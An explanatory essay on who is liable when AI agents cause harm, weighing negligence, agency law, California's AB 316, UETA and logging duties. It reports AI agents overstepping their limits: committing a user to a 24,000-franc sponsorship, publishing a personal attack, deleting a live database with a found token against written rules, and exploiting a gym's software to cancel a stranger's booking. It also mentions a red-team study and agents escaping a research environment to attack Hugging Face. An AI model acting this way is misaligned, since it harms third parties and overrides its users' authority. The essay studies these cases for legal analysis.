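# Liability for AI Agents' Actions: Requesters, Developers and Owners

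## The parties, the harm and the legal terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, email, code or payments. When an agent causes harm, liability law decides whether the loss falls on the person who asked for the work, a company that built the agent, the person or firm that runs it or, if none of them has to pay, the victim. Most of that law in the United States and Europe is much older than AI, and courts and legislatures are still working out how it applies to agents.

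In a hypothetical case, a customer of an online shoe shop asks the shop's AI agent to refund her leaking boots. The shop rents the agent from a software company. The agent approves the refund and emails her a confirmation, but it attaches a spreadsheet of every refund the shop paid that month, with the names, addresses and bank details of 212 other customers. She opens the email on a shared computer at work, and someone there copies the file. A week later, $3,000 is missing from the bank account of one of those 212 customers.

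Leaks of this sort do happen, at least when people are trying to make agents fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own isolated machines, and asked twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The documented failures included agents obeying people who had no authority over them and disclosing sensitive information. Because the researchers were trying to cause trouble, the study doesn't show how often an ordinary refund request would lead to a leak.

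### Requester, developer, owner

The requester is the person whose instruction sets the agent to work, here the customer with the boots. The developer is whoever builds the model or the agent software. The owner is the person or firm that runs the agent under its own authority and grants it access, here the shop, which opened its mailbox and refund records to the agent. Statutes usually call the owner a "deployer" or "operator". The shop only rents the software, but it counts as the owner because it can narrow the agent's access or switch it off. Shapira and colleagues use "owner" in much the same way, and call anyone who deals with an agent but lacks that control a "non-owner". The customer is both a requester and a non-owner.

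Requester, developer and owner are roles, and one person can hold several. Someone who runs an agent on her own laptop and tells it to book a trip is both requester and owner. If she also wrote the agent, she is a developer too.

Several parties may also be involved in building one agent. The company that rents out the refund agent probably did not train the language model inside it, so there is a model developer, an agent builder who gave the model instructions and tools, and perhaps a tool provider who supplied the email connector. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven stages in building and running an AI system, from collecting training data to monitoring the system in use. A different entity may handle each stage, sometimes in a different country. The party closest to the victim does not always have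 the most influence over what went wrong. In the paper's example of a medical diagnosis system, the healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but had little say in its design, while a data company that has no contact with patients may have shaped it a great deal.

### Why the agent itself cannot pay

A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties in law. AI systems are neither, so, as the Law Commission points out, nobody can sue or prosecute one. The position is not peculiar to England. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, surveyed the law and found that it treats AI systems as objects everywhere that it has ruled on the matter. Their comparison is with a dog, which can bite but cannot owe anyone money; its owner can. (Courts do sometimes hear cases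 named after objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* from 1828. That is a device for settling claims to property when the owner is unknown or absent, and nobody holds the casks responsible.)

The agent has no assets either. Even if a court let the man with the sandals sue the refund agent and he won, he could not collect any money from it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes to remedy both defects with special corporations, which would require new law. These corporations would hold assets and answer in court for whatever AI systems did in their name. Such a corporation could not argue that one of its sub-agents had exceeded its powers, because the law would not treat the sub-agent as separate from the corporation.

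Under current law, a verdict that an AI system was partly at fault can reduce the compensation of a victim who did nothing wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, starts from the fact that some legal person must absorb any share of fault that jurors assign to the AI. That person may be the owner or user, who then pays more, or the victim, who then receives less.

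*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that California's statute AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. The law firm Baker McKenzie's overview, *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), describes the statute as part of a wider pattern in which the humans and entities behind an agent are generally held accountable. AB 316 does not specify which of them should pay, or how much.

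### What a victim has to prove

The man who lost $3,000 would bring a civil claim to recover the money. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes in order to punish. The standards of proof differ. In England, according to the Law Commission, a civil claimant must show that his version is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, and the accused person or company must have had it, regardless of what information the agent had.

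His most likely claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a primer from the research arm of the US Congress, sets out five elements that a plaintiff must ordinarily prove, if the two parts of causation are counted separately.

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Duties vary: a motorist owes other road users reasonable care, the Congressional Research Service notes, while a doctor must meet the standard of the medical community. A shop that stores its customers' bank details very probably owes them care in handling those details. Whether the model developer, who has never heard of the shop, owes them anything is much less clear.
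2. **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that duty. Perhaps the shop opened the whole refund file to an agent that needed one row of it, or the agent builder never tested what the agent attaches to emails.
3. **Factual cause.** But for the breach, the loss would not have happened. This can be hard to show when nobody knows why the agent attached the file, because then nobody knows whether more testing would have caught it. The complaint about access is easier to prove, since an agent that cannot open a file cannot send it.
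4. **Foreseeability.** The harm was a reasonably foreseeable result of the breach. American lawyers discuss this under "proximate cause". A defendant may also argue that some intervening event, here the thief at the office, broke the chain.
5. **Damage.** The victim suffered a loss that the law recognises. The man has one. The other 211 customers, whose details leaked but whose money is still there, may struggle on this point.

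The fourth element of negligence seems somewhat less of an obstacle to claims about AI than most writing on the subject suggests. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers would say that they could not have foreseen this. But the harm only has to be a foreseeable risk of the activity, even if the exact mechanism was not foreseen, and a machine moving around a house with an infant in it plainly carries that risk. The claim is more likely to fail on breach. If the makers took every reasonable precaution, they were not careless, and the family recovers nothing in negligence. Similarly, in the spreadsheet example, a data leak is an obvious risk of giving an agent a mailbox and a customer file, but a shop that had taken proper care would have a good answer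 to the claim.

Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for the harm whether or not it took reasonable care. This sometimes applies to owners of animals, and it applies to commercial sellers under much of product liability, the law on harm caused by defective products. One rationale for holding sellers strictly liable, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business is often better placed than the injured person to bear the loss or insure against it. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the injury. The victim may also have to show that an AI agent is a "product". The Law Gazette reported in 2026 that strict liability under Britain's Consumer Protection Act does not extend to pure software.

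Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relation to them. If a human clerk had attached the spreadsheet, the shop would have had to pay for the clerk's carelessness, however well it had hired and trained. There are policy reasons to treat the agent like the clerk. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* suggests that applying the same standard to agents and employees might discourage firms from replacing staff with agents, since a firm could not avoid liability by pointing to a machine's "autonomy" any more than to an employee's. But the doctrine requires a wrongdoer. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, says that in English law nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person, although an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one.

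### Why agents are harder than chatbots

A chatbot produces text, and a person then decides what to do with it. In Yao's example, a user asks for a draft email, the model writes it, and she chooses whether to send it. Yao contrasts this short causal chain with what happens when she tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter her card details and complete the purchase without further input from her. Baker McKenzie describes the change as a move "from content into conduct", which brings in the laws that govern action, including those on agency, contract and computer access.

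*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that a single prompt may lead to hundreds of decisions and interactions. Some are easy to foresee because the task requires them, such as opening the mail program to send an email, but others are not. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), one general instruction to a commercial coding tool can now launch teams of sub-agents, which makes it even harder to trace a harmful step back to the user's words.

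Yao retells an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

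Heyneman did not choose the sponsorship, and it is hard to believe that any developer foresaw it. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that the basic difficulty for tort law is that AI systems act in ways that nobody explicitly programmed and that neither developers nor deployers can entirely foresee, which weakens the link between human intent and the system's behaviour. One reply is that courts should assess foreseeability at a general level, since this class of failure is predictable even when the particular failure isn't. Yao accepts that this helps to establish that somebody owed a duty of care. It helps much less in dividing the blame among several people who could all have predicted some kind of trouble.

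Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries, that it "remains uncertain" whether existing liability frameworks can deal adequately with harms from AI. They point out that victims can already sue under tort and contract law. But harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

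A group of English lawyers is more confident. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which promotes the use of English law for new technology, published its final statement on the subject in July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. The Law Gazette reported that the lawyers found no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply to AI failures, though they also noted that no court appeared to have applied it to one yet. Lavy conceded two possible gaps, harm that follows from a perfectly reasonable deployment and harm whose cause nobody can prove, but thought the second more theoretical than real, because courts have resolved hard causation problems before, as in claims over the asbestos cancer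 mesothelioma. This confidence is mostly about whether the legal categories fit, so it is compatible with doubt about whether a victim could establish the facts and find the right defendant.

### Open-ended requests and default-deny rules

Heyneman's instruction and "I would like my money back" were both open-ended requests, which state a goal and leave the agent to choose the means. Such requests account for most of agents' usefulness and most of the difficulty in determining who authorised what.

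One proposed remedy is a default-deny rule, which forbids an agent from taking any action that nobody has specifically permitted. Under the opposite rule, the agent may do anything that nobody has forbidden.

The rule for what an agent may do unasked affects who pays for harm as well as how engineers build the agent, because it largely settles what the requester can be said to have authorised. Lawyers call this the agent's scope of authority. Heyneman asked his agent to get him into Davos and said nothing about sponsorships. If an agent may do anything its instructions don't rule out, the organisers can argue that his request covered buying a sponsorship. If it needs explicit permission to spend money, he can reply that he never gave it. The rule also makes it important to know who wrote the list of permitted actions. In the refund case, that was the shop or the agent builder, not the customer,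 who never saw a list.

The businessman in Davos never saw one either. Long before any agents were software, agency law (the rules on acting for another person) had answers to the question of whether a private limit on an agent's powers binds an outsider who had no way of knowing about it.

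## Tracing an action back to what was asked

Agency law mostly protects outsiders who deal with an agent. An agent's scope of authority includes what the principal (the person the agent acts for) expressly permits and whatever else the job reasonably requires, so a clerk whose employer sends him to buy a van may also sign the sales form. Under the rule of apparent authority, a deal also binds the principal if his words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may make it, even if he privately told the agent not to.

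The sponsorship in Davos might have bound Heyneman to the organisers, depending on what he had led them to believe. He would also have to bear any cost himself unless he could recover it from a company behind the agent. His chances of recovery depend on who chose each step between his request and the sponsorship.

### The Davos case, step by step

Yao describes an agent's work as a sequence in which the user gives an instruction and the agent breaks it into subgoals, picks tools, checks the results and sometimes revises the subgoals. At any point the agent may depart from what the user meant, what the developer anticipated, or both.

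| Step | In the Davos case | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings | Heyneman |
| Subgoals | Find people connected to the event and approach them | The agent |
| Tool calls | Send messages and negotiate with a Swiss businessman | The agent, using access that a person had given it |
| Commitment | Agree to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship | The agent, while Heyneman slept |
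| Harm | A threat to bar him, then a payment of nearly 4,000 euros | The organisers, then Heyneman |

Where the table names the agent, the tracing has to continue, because the agent cannot pay. The model developer and the agent builder shaped how the agent turns a goal into subgoals. Someone connected it to a messaging account, and someone decided, or never considered, whether it could agree to a price without asking. Heyneman may have done this if he set up the agent himself, but Yao does not say who configured it.

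The agent also departed from the request gradually. Anyone who asks for meetings expects the agent to write to people, and probably expects some negotiation. Yao places the departure at the point where the agent agreed to pay. Authority therefore has to be assessed for each act, since one night's work included acts inside the agent's authority and at least one outside it.

### Yao's framework

Yao sorts such cases using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what makes two people's conduct a joint activity rather than two separate ones. On this account, each person intends that they do the thing together, their plans mesh, each adjusts to the other, both stay committed, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Yao argues that AI agents imitate these conditions well enough for people to relax their supervision, but doesn't claim that the agents meet them. Yao also argues that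 a court can often locate the fault by asking which condition failed. The framework has three categories (pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift), and Yao matches each to existing legal doctrine.

When a person uses an AI purely as a tool, they control every step, as with a calculator or a search engine. There is no shared plan to examine, and the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.

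In one of the two types of collaborative planning, the human sets the goal and the agent works out the means, as in Davos, where Heyneman specified only a result. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. Under the common law's control test, someone who directs how the work is done is an employer and is generally liable for the worker's torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), while someone who specifies only the result has hired a contractor and generally isn't liable.

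The comparison is helpful but incomplete. When a human contractor causes harm, the victim can sue the contractor. Here the contractor is software, so Yao shifts liability to the developer or deployer that left the agent free to make large commitments. The contractor rule doesn't justify that shift, which needs a separate basis, such as carelessness or a defect. The comparison is also limited because the control test is a rule about torts. Brokers and lawyers are often independent contractors and can still commit their clients to a deal, so the test would not by itself free Heyneman from the sponsorship.

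In the other type of collaborative planning, the AI system makes a recommendation and the human carries it out. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The doctrine for professionals who rely on a consultant applies here. They must question the advice, and they share the blame if they accept something plainly unreasonable. But if the consultant presented guesses as established fact, liability can shift back to the consultant for negligent misrepresentation. Yao would therefore look at what the lawyers saw on screen. The lawyers are mainly at fault if the system labelled the citations as unverified text and displayed an instruction to check a legal database, but the developer may also be liable if the system presented invented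 cases as though it had retrieved them.

Autonomous drift covers cases where an agent has completely abandoned the user's goal. Yao's example draws on lawsuits against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. In it, a chatbot's conversation with a vulnerable user gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm, though the user never asked for this. Under the matching doctrine, an employer stops being liable for employees once they abandon its business for their own. By analogy, the user is not liable, and the developer faces strict product liability for a design that allowed the drift.

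To decide between these categories, Yao would have a court take the specific harmful step and put four questions to the log:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, in ordinary means-end terms?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent, without confirmation, do something irreversible, legally consequential, harmful to third parties or outside the user's ordinary environment?

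A case stays in collaborative planning if a chain connects the goal to the step, even if nobody authorised the step. Otherwise, it is drift. The question about confirmation determines whether the agent should have stopped and asked, but doesn't affect the category.

### When the request can be read both ways

Heyneman's request could have meant "write to people and see who is interested" or "get me in, whatever it takes". Sponsorship is a way into many conferences, so the broader reading was not absurd.

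Yao accepts that the usual language about scope of authorisation can be read either way here. The four questions give the same category on both readings, because a sponsorship is a means of getting into Davos whether or not Heyneman would have approved of it. That leaves the question of whether the agent had authority, which Yao settles with a presumption that a general request for access or meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. If the user had knowingly given the agent blanket power to sign contracts or make payments, he could bear part of the fault.

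That seems right for 24,000 francs but is less obvious for a 60-franc registration fee, and a request to book the cheapest flight must authorise some spending or it is pointless. The presumption should probably be weaker for smaller sums and for spending closer to the words of the request. It also makes sense to consider how much delay or trouble asking first would have caused. Heyneman's agent could have left him a message and waited until morning.

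A user may also turn off the agent's questions by switching to an autonomous mode. Yao treats a knowing switch as a new event in the log, which can increase the user's share of fault if the warning was specific and proportionate to the risk. But a user who allows an agent to "send replies autonomously" has not permitted it to invent defamatory claims about someone.

A software maintainer named Shambaugh reported that in February 2026 a coding agent published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The person running the agent had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog about the work, and had not read the post before it was published. Yao describes the episode as starting with collaborative planning, moving towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, and raising the problem of missing confirmation when the agent published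 it.

This case shows a weakness in the question about means and ends. If the log had contained the line "public criticism may persuade the maintainer to accept the code", it would have linked the operator's goal to the attack, and the case would arguably have stayed in collaborative planning. Without that line, the attack looks like drift. Two agents could publish the same post and fall under different doctrines because one had generated a sentence of justification. The question about confirmation is more reliable, since publishing accusations about a named person is consequential whatever the log contains about motive. Yao concedes that nobody has yet tested the framework against decided cases. Yao would also build the confirmation duty into a wider "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers.

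### Liability by level of autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, classifies the whole system instead of the single step. It ranks agents on five levels by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside tools they can use. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At level 5, it decides and acts mostly alone, and more of the liability shifts to developers. The brief is inconsistent about where this shift begins. Its summary puts it at level 3, but the main text puts it at level 4 and treats users of level 3 agents as still in charge.

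The model is British law on self-driving cars, which shifts responsibility away from the person in the car once the car is driving itself. Insurers compensate the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident. Interface admits that the parallel is imperfect. Cars operate in a more bounded domain than agents, and a self-driving car needs official authorisation before it can go on British roads, whereas no authority authorises AI agents. The brief therefore leaves users with a duty of care in choosing and overseeing an agent, even at level 5. Otherwise people could deploy the most autonomous agent available and assume that they were not responsible for what it did.

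On the Davos facts, Yao's control test favours Heyneman, and so does the scale, because an agent that negotiates with strangers overnight belongs near the top. The two schemes would give different results if the agent had woken him, shown him the price and received his approval. The scale would still lean towards holding the developer responsible, because the agent would still be highly autonomous. Yao would hold Heyneman responsible for a step that he knowingly approved.

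The opposite can happen with a simple agent. A calendar assistant that can only propose meeting times might one day start sending insults to the user's colleagues. Because the assistant is low on the scale, the user would bear most of the liability. Yao, however, would classify the insults as drift and hold the developer liable.

Yao's method seems better for deciding a lawsuit, because the same agent can take one action on explicit instructions and the next without instructions from anyone. The scale is more useful before anything has gone wrong. An insurer could price a policy by level, and a legislature could reserve strict liability for level 5, as Interface suggests it might. Interface also expects developers to add approval steps and other controls if that would keep their agents at a lower level with less legal risk. But the scale has only two groups, developers and users, so in the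 refund case "user" could mean the shop, which chose the agent, or the customer, who had no idea how autonomous it was.

### Why autonomy is no excuse

Under both schemes, the user's liability can be reduced because an agent acted on its own, but neither scheme lets everyone behind the agent escape liability for that reason. In California, AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously. It has been in force since January 2026 as the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The bar extends to anyone who "used" the AI system, so it covers requesters and owners as well as developers.

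The legislature was acting mostly as a precaution. *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for the state's senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence, but it did find an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

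Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude any evidence of how an AI system had behaved, even if it bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. A September 2025 amendment addressed this, and the statute now expressly preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The comparative fault rule divides blame, and usually damages, by each party's share.

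If Heyneman sued the agent's developer in California, the developer could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted by itself. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent buying a sponsorship, or that Heyneman had been careless with the agent's settings. The words "person or entity" also suggest that the developer could not assign a share of the blame to the agent, as the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* could. The statute bars the defense "it acted autonomously" but seems to allow "it acted so unpredictably that we could not have foreseen this". These are hard to separate because a defendant would prove both with much the same evidence, and no court appears to have drawn the line yet.

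Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has reached a similar position without a new statute. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", people would not ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson said that existing consumer protection and product liability law should be tried before anyone writes new laws.

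*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that these remarks do not bind any court. They also do not amount to a general theory that developers are liable. In 2024 Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the supplier of a tool with lawful uses is responsible for a customer's deception only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer plans to deceive.

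Ferguson also said that when AI companies had described a system as slipping out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. That isn't true of every incident. Brinsa recounts that in April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding the company's live database, along with the backups. This took about nine seconds. The agent broke written safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

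Nobody told the agent to delete the database, but it used only the access it had. In a case like this, tracing the access is more useful than tracing the instruction. Somebody left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and the cloud provider's system carried out the deletion without a second confirmation.

California's attorney general has gone further in rejecting the description of AI as "rogue". In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over an incident that July in which agents running on experimental models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper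 oversight. The suit relies on older laws rather than AB 316, but it directly addresses foreseeability, the issue on which AB 316 leaves defendants the most room to argue.

### Logs as evidence

An action can be traced back to a request only if somebody kept a record. For the Davos case, Yao would want the exact instruction, the agent's searches and messages, the negotiation, the payment terms, and any approval or warning that Heyneman saw. The record of the attack on Shambaugh would be messier, perhaps spread over configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts, comments and the logs of several platforms.

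Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan thinks amounts to a federal standard in practice. To survive an FTC inquiry, a company would need logs that nobody can alter, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the system enforced. This is a columnist's prediction, but the list is sensible because it covers access as well as instructions.

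The company most likely to be sued usually holds the log, and without a rule to discourage incomplete logs, a developer would do better in court by recording less. Yao proposes that courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design. A judge could also let the jury assume that the missing part was unfavourable to the company, or make the company disprove the claim. Courts already do such things when a party destroys documents.

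A log is also better evidence of what happened than of why. After the deletion, the PocketOS agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. Because the model generated this text after the fact, it may or may not describe what led to the deletion. The record of which file the agent opened and which token it used is better evidence.

### Chains of agents

Suppose Heyneman's agent had passed the negotiation to an events agent from another company, which then called a payments agent from a third. Each company would hold part of the record. Heyneman's request for a "speaking slot, or at least meetings" might have reached the events agent as "secure participation, sponsorship acceptable". The dispute could depend on that second wording, which no human would have written or read.

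Srinivasan argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (2026) that the law of AI agents still assumes one developer, one deployer and one user. Product liability rules for components assume that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance, whereas one agent may pick another while the task is running. Vicarious liability needs a principal who authorised the act, and the owner of the first agent may not know which others it called. A victim could sue all the companies together, but would struggle to show what each had contributed, because most systems do not record what passes between agents.

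Srinivasan also complains that AB 316 does not specify which of the companies loses the autonomy defence. Under the statute's wording, all of them seem to lose it, if each developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused the harm. The real difficulty is that the statute still lets each company present evidence that the others were at fault, and if nobody can reconstruct the handoffs, all of them can do so with some plausibility.

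Srinivasan would first require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Recording who built an agent requires a reliable way to identify it, since even a complete log is of little use if nobody can connect the agent that took the harmful step to a company. Some of the technical groundwork exists. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority in February 2026, and an open-source project called OpenTelemetry has published common formats for recording what agents do, though no law yet requires companies to use them.

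Technical identification may still not be enough. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it was using. In the PocketOS incident, for example, the token was genuine, but nobody had meant the agent to have it. Blycha and colleagues want an independent registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person, with machine-readable legal terms that a system checks before each act. A registry would give a victim someone to sue, but only if the agent's owner had registered it.

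Legislators could also decide in advance who pays when an action can't be traced through the chain of agents. Srinivasan suggests, among other options, presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent, the one that received the user's request and handed out the work, is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. This could be harsh on a developer that never chose the other agents. But that developer is much better placed than the victim to demand the other companies' logs, and it could have limited which outside agents its own agent could call.

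## When the requester is liable

The person who sets an agent to work can be liable for its actions in three ways. First, the agent may make a contract in the requester's name, which the other side can enforce even if the requester took every care. Second, the requester may be liable in negligence if they were careless in instructing the agent, supervising it or relying on its output. Third, the requester may be liable for deliberate wrongdoing if they wanted an unlawful result and used the agent to get it, so this claim depends on what they had in mind.

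### The fitness-class incident

A minor incident at an Australian gym raises all three questions. In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne, wanted a place in a popular pilates class. According to Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, he gave the task to OpenClaw, software that lets people run an AI agent from a chat app, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. He had already used OpenClaw to manage his email and book restaurants. The incident became widely known in August, when ABC News in Australia reported it.

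Bird first asked the agent for a booking. It found a flaw in the gym's software, reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and told him what it had done. He then asked about moving up the waiting list for another class. The agent found that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the one at the top of the list. It described this to Bird as a test and told him he had moved from fourth place to third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, which it couldn't do, and then had it write a security report and alert the gym.

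The wording of the second request matters, and the accounts differ slightly, though they could all be true. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Bird asked the agent to move him up the list, while Tidy reports that he wondered whether it could. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user*, stresses that Bird never asked it to remove anybody. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wrote that Bird had not explicitly approved the removal.

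Other details are less certain. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* says the agent booked classes weeks too early, while Tidy and Sharma say months. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the stranger lost a place in the class, but the agent's message refers to a place on the waiting list. Nearly everything comes from Bird's account and the messages that ABC News quoted. Bird has since deleted his blog post about the incident and declined a BBC interview, and some online commenters doubt that it happened. The incident is therefore more useful as a test case than as evidence of how agents behave.

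### Contracts that an agent makes

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. Suppose the room costs $1,400 a night and the hotel seeks payment.

The hotel could argue that the agent had actual authority, meaning that the user's request covered the booking. With a human assistant, this would depend on what the assistant could reasonably have thought she wanted. Software has no understanding that a court can examine, so a judge would probably ask how a sensible assistant would have read the same request. If she normally pays $200, the request very likely didn't cover a $1,400 booking.

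The hotel's better argument is apparent authority, which must be based on the user's own words or conduct. An agent can't create it just by saying it has permission. But giving an agent a working payment card and access to a personal email account counts as conduct, and a hotel that receives an ordinary booking with a valid card has little reason to question it. The user would probably owe the hotel whatever its cancellation terms required, and her private idea of a good price would matter only in a dispute with the agent's supplier.

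Agency law does not fit software perfectly. Pearson notes in *Whodunit?* (*Arizona State Law Journal*, 2026) that an agency relationship arises when both sides agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. Software can't agree to anything in the legal sense. American law on electronic transactions avoids the problem by treating the software as a tool of the person who uses it.

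The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 14, as it appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction*, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. UETA's drafters expected that software might one day act autonomously and left courts room to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

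Section 14 defeats the objection that no human read the contract, but it doesn't establish that the user authorised that contract. If a court treated the agent literally as a tool, the user might owe for anything it booked, including forty hotel rooms. If the court borrowed the limits of agency law, she would not be liable for any booking that no reasonable hotel could think she had allowed. The second approach seems better for an agent that chooses how to carry out a task, because its user is much less able to predict the result than someone who sets up a simple reordering program.

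Section 10 of UETA also covers errors. The District of Columbia's version applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. If a shopper types 11 instead of 1 and the shop's system gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can avoid being bound by the order. To do so, she must tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything she received, and not have benefited from it.

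This rule is of little use to the hotel guest, because the error was her own agent's bad choice and not a slip she made while dealing with the hotel's system. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually releases one mistaken party only if the other had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. If the hotel's website showed a page for checking the price, her agent may have clicked through it without her seeing it.

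In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill on consumer agents that addresses some related problems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would let users delegate their access to large online platforms to an AI agent. Platforms would have to admit registered agents on the same terms as the user. Agents and, in effect, the companies providing them would owe users duties that no contract could waive, including following the user's instructions and expectations, avoiding foreseeable harm and keeping auditable records. The Federal Trade Commission could remove a provider from the register for breaking the rules. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the June draft, describes the obligations to users as a duty of loyalty. That draft would also require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation.

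The hotel guest could therefore complain that the provider had ignored her expectations. But, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the bill does not specify when an agent legally binds its user. It also does not divide the loss among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent does something unauthorised. The bill might even weaken the guest's position against the hotel, since a hotel that sees a registered agent with verified authorisation has more reason to believe the booking is genuine. Much would depend on whether the verification showed her limits, such as a maximum price, as well as her identity. The bill would have the standards agency NIST identify protocols for delegating limited authority, which could allow verification to show those limits.

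In the fitness-class incident, contract law offers little to the stranger on the waiting list, who had no contract with Bird. But if the gym's membership terms forbid interfering with other people's bookings, Bird arguably broke them through his agent, and the gym would not need to prove that he was careless. The gym could probably also cancel the classes booked too far ahead, because Bird knew from his agent that only a fault had let those bookings through. Under a rule like UETA's, two computer systems can make a booking without human involvement, but a customer who knows of such a fault usually can't hold the business to the booking.

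### Careless instruction, supervision and reliance

A requester can be negligent before, during or after the agent's work. Telling an agent with a payment card to get a ticket "whatever it costs" is careless instruction. Leaving it to negotiate overnight, as happened in the Davos case, may be careless supervision. Using its output without checking it may be careless reliance.

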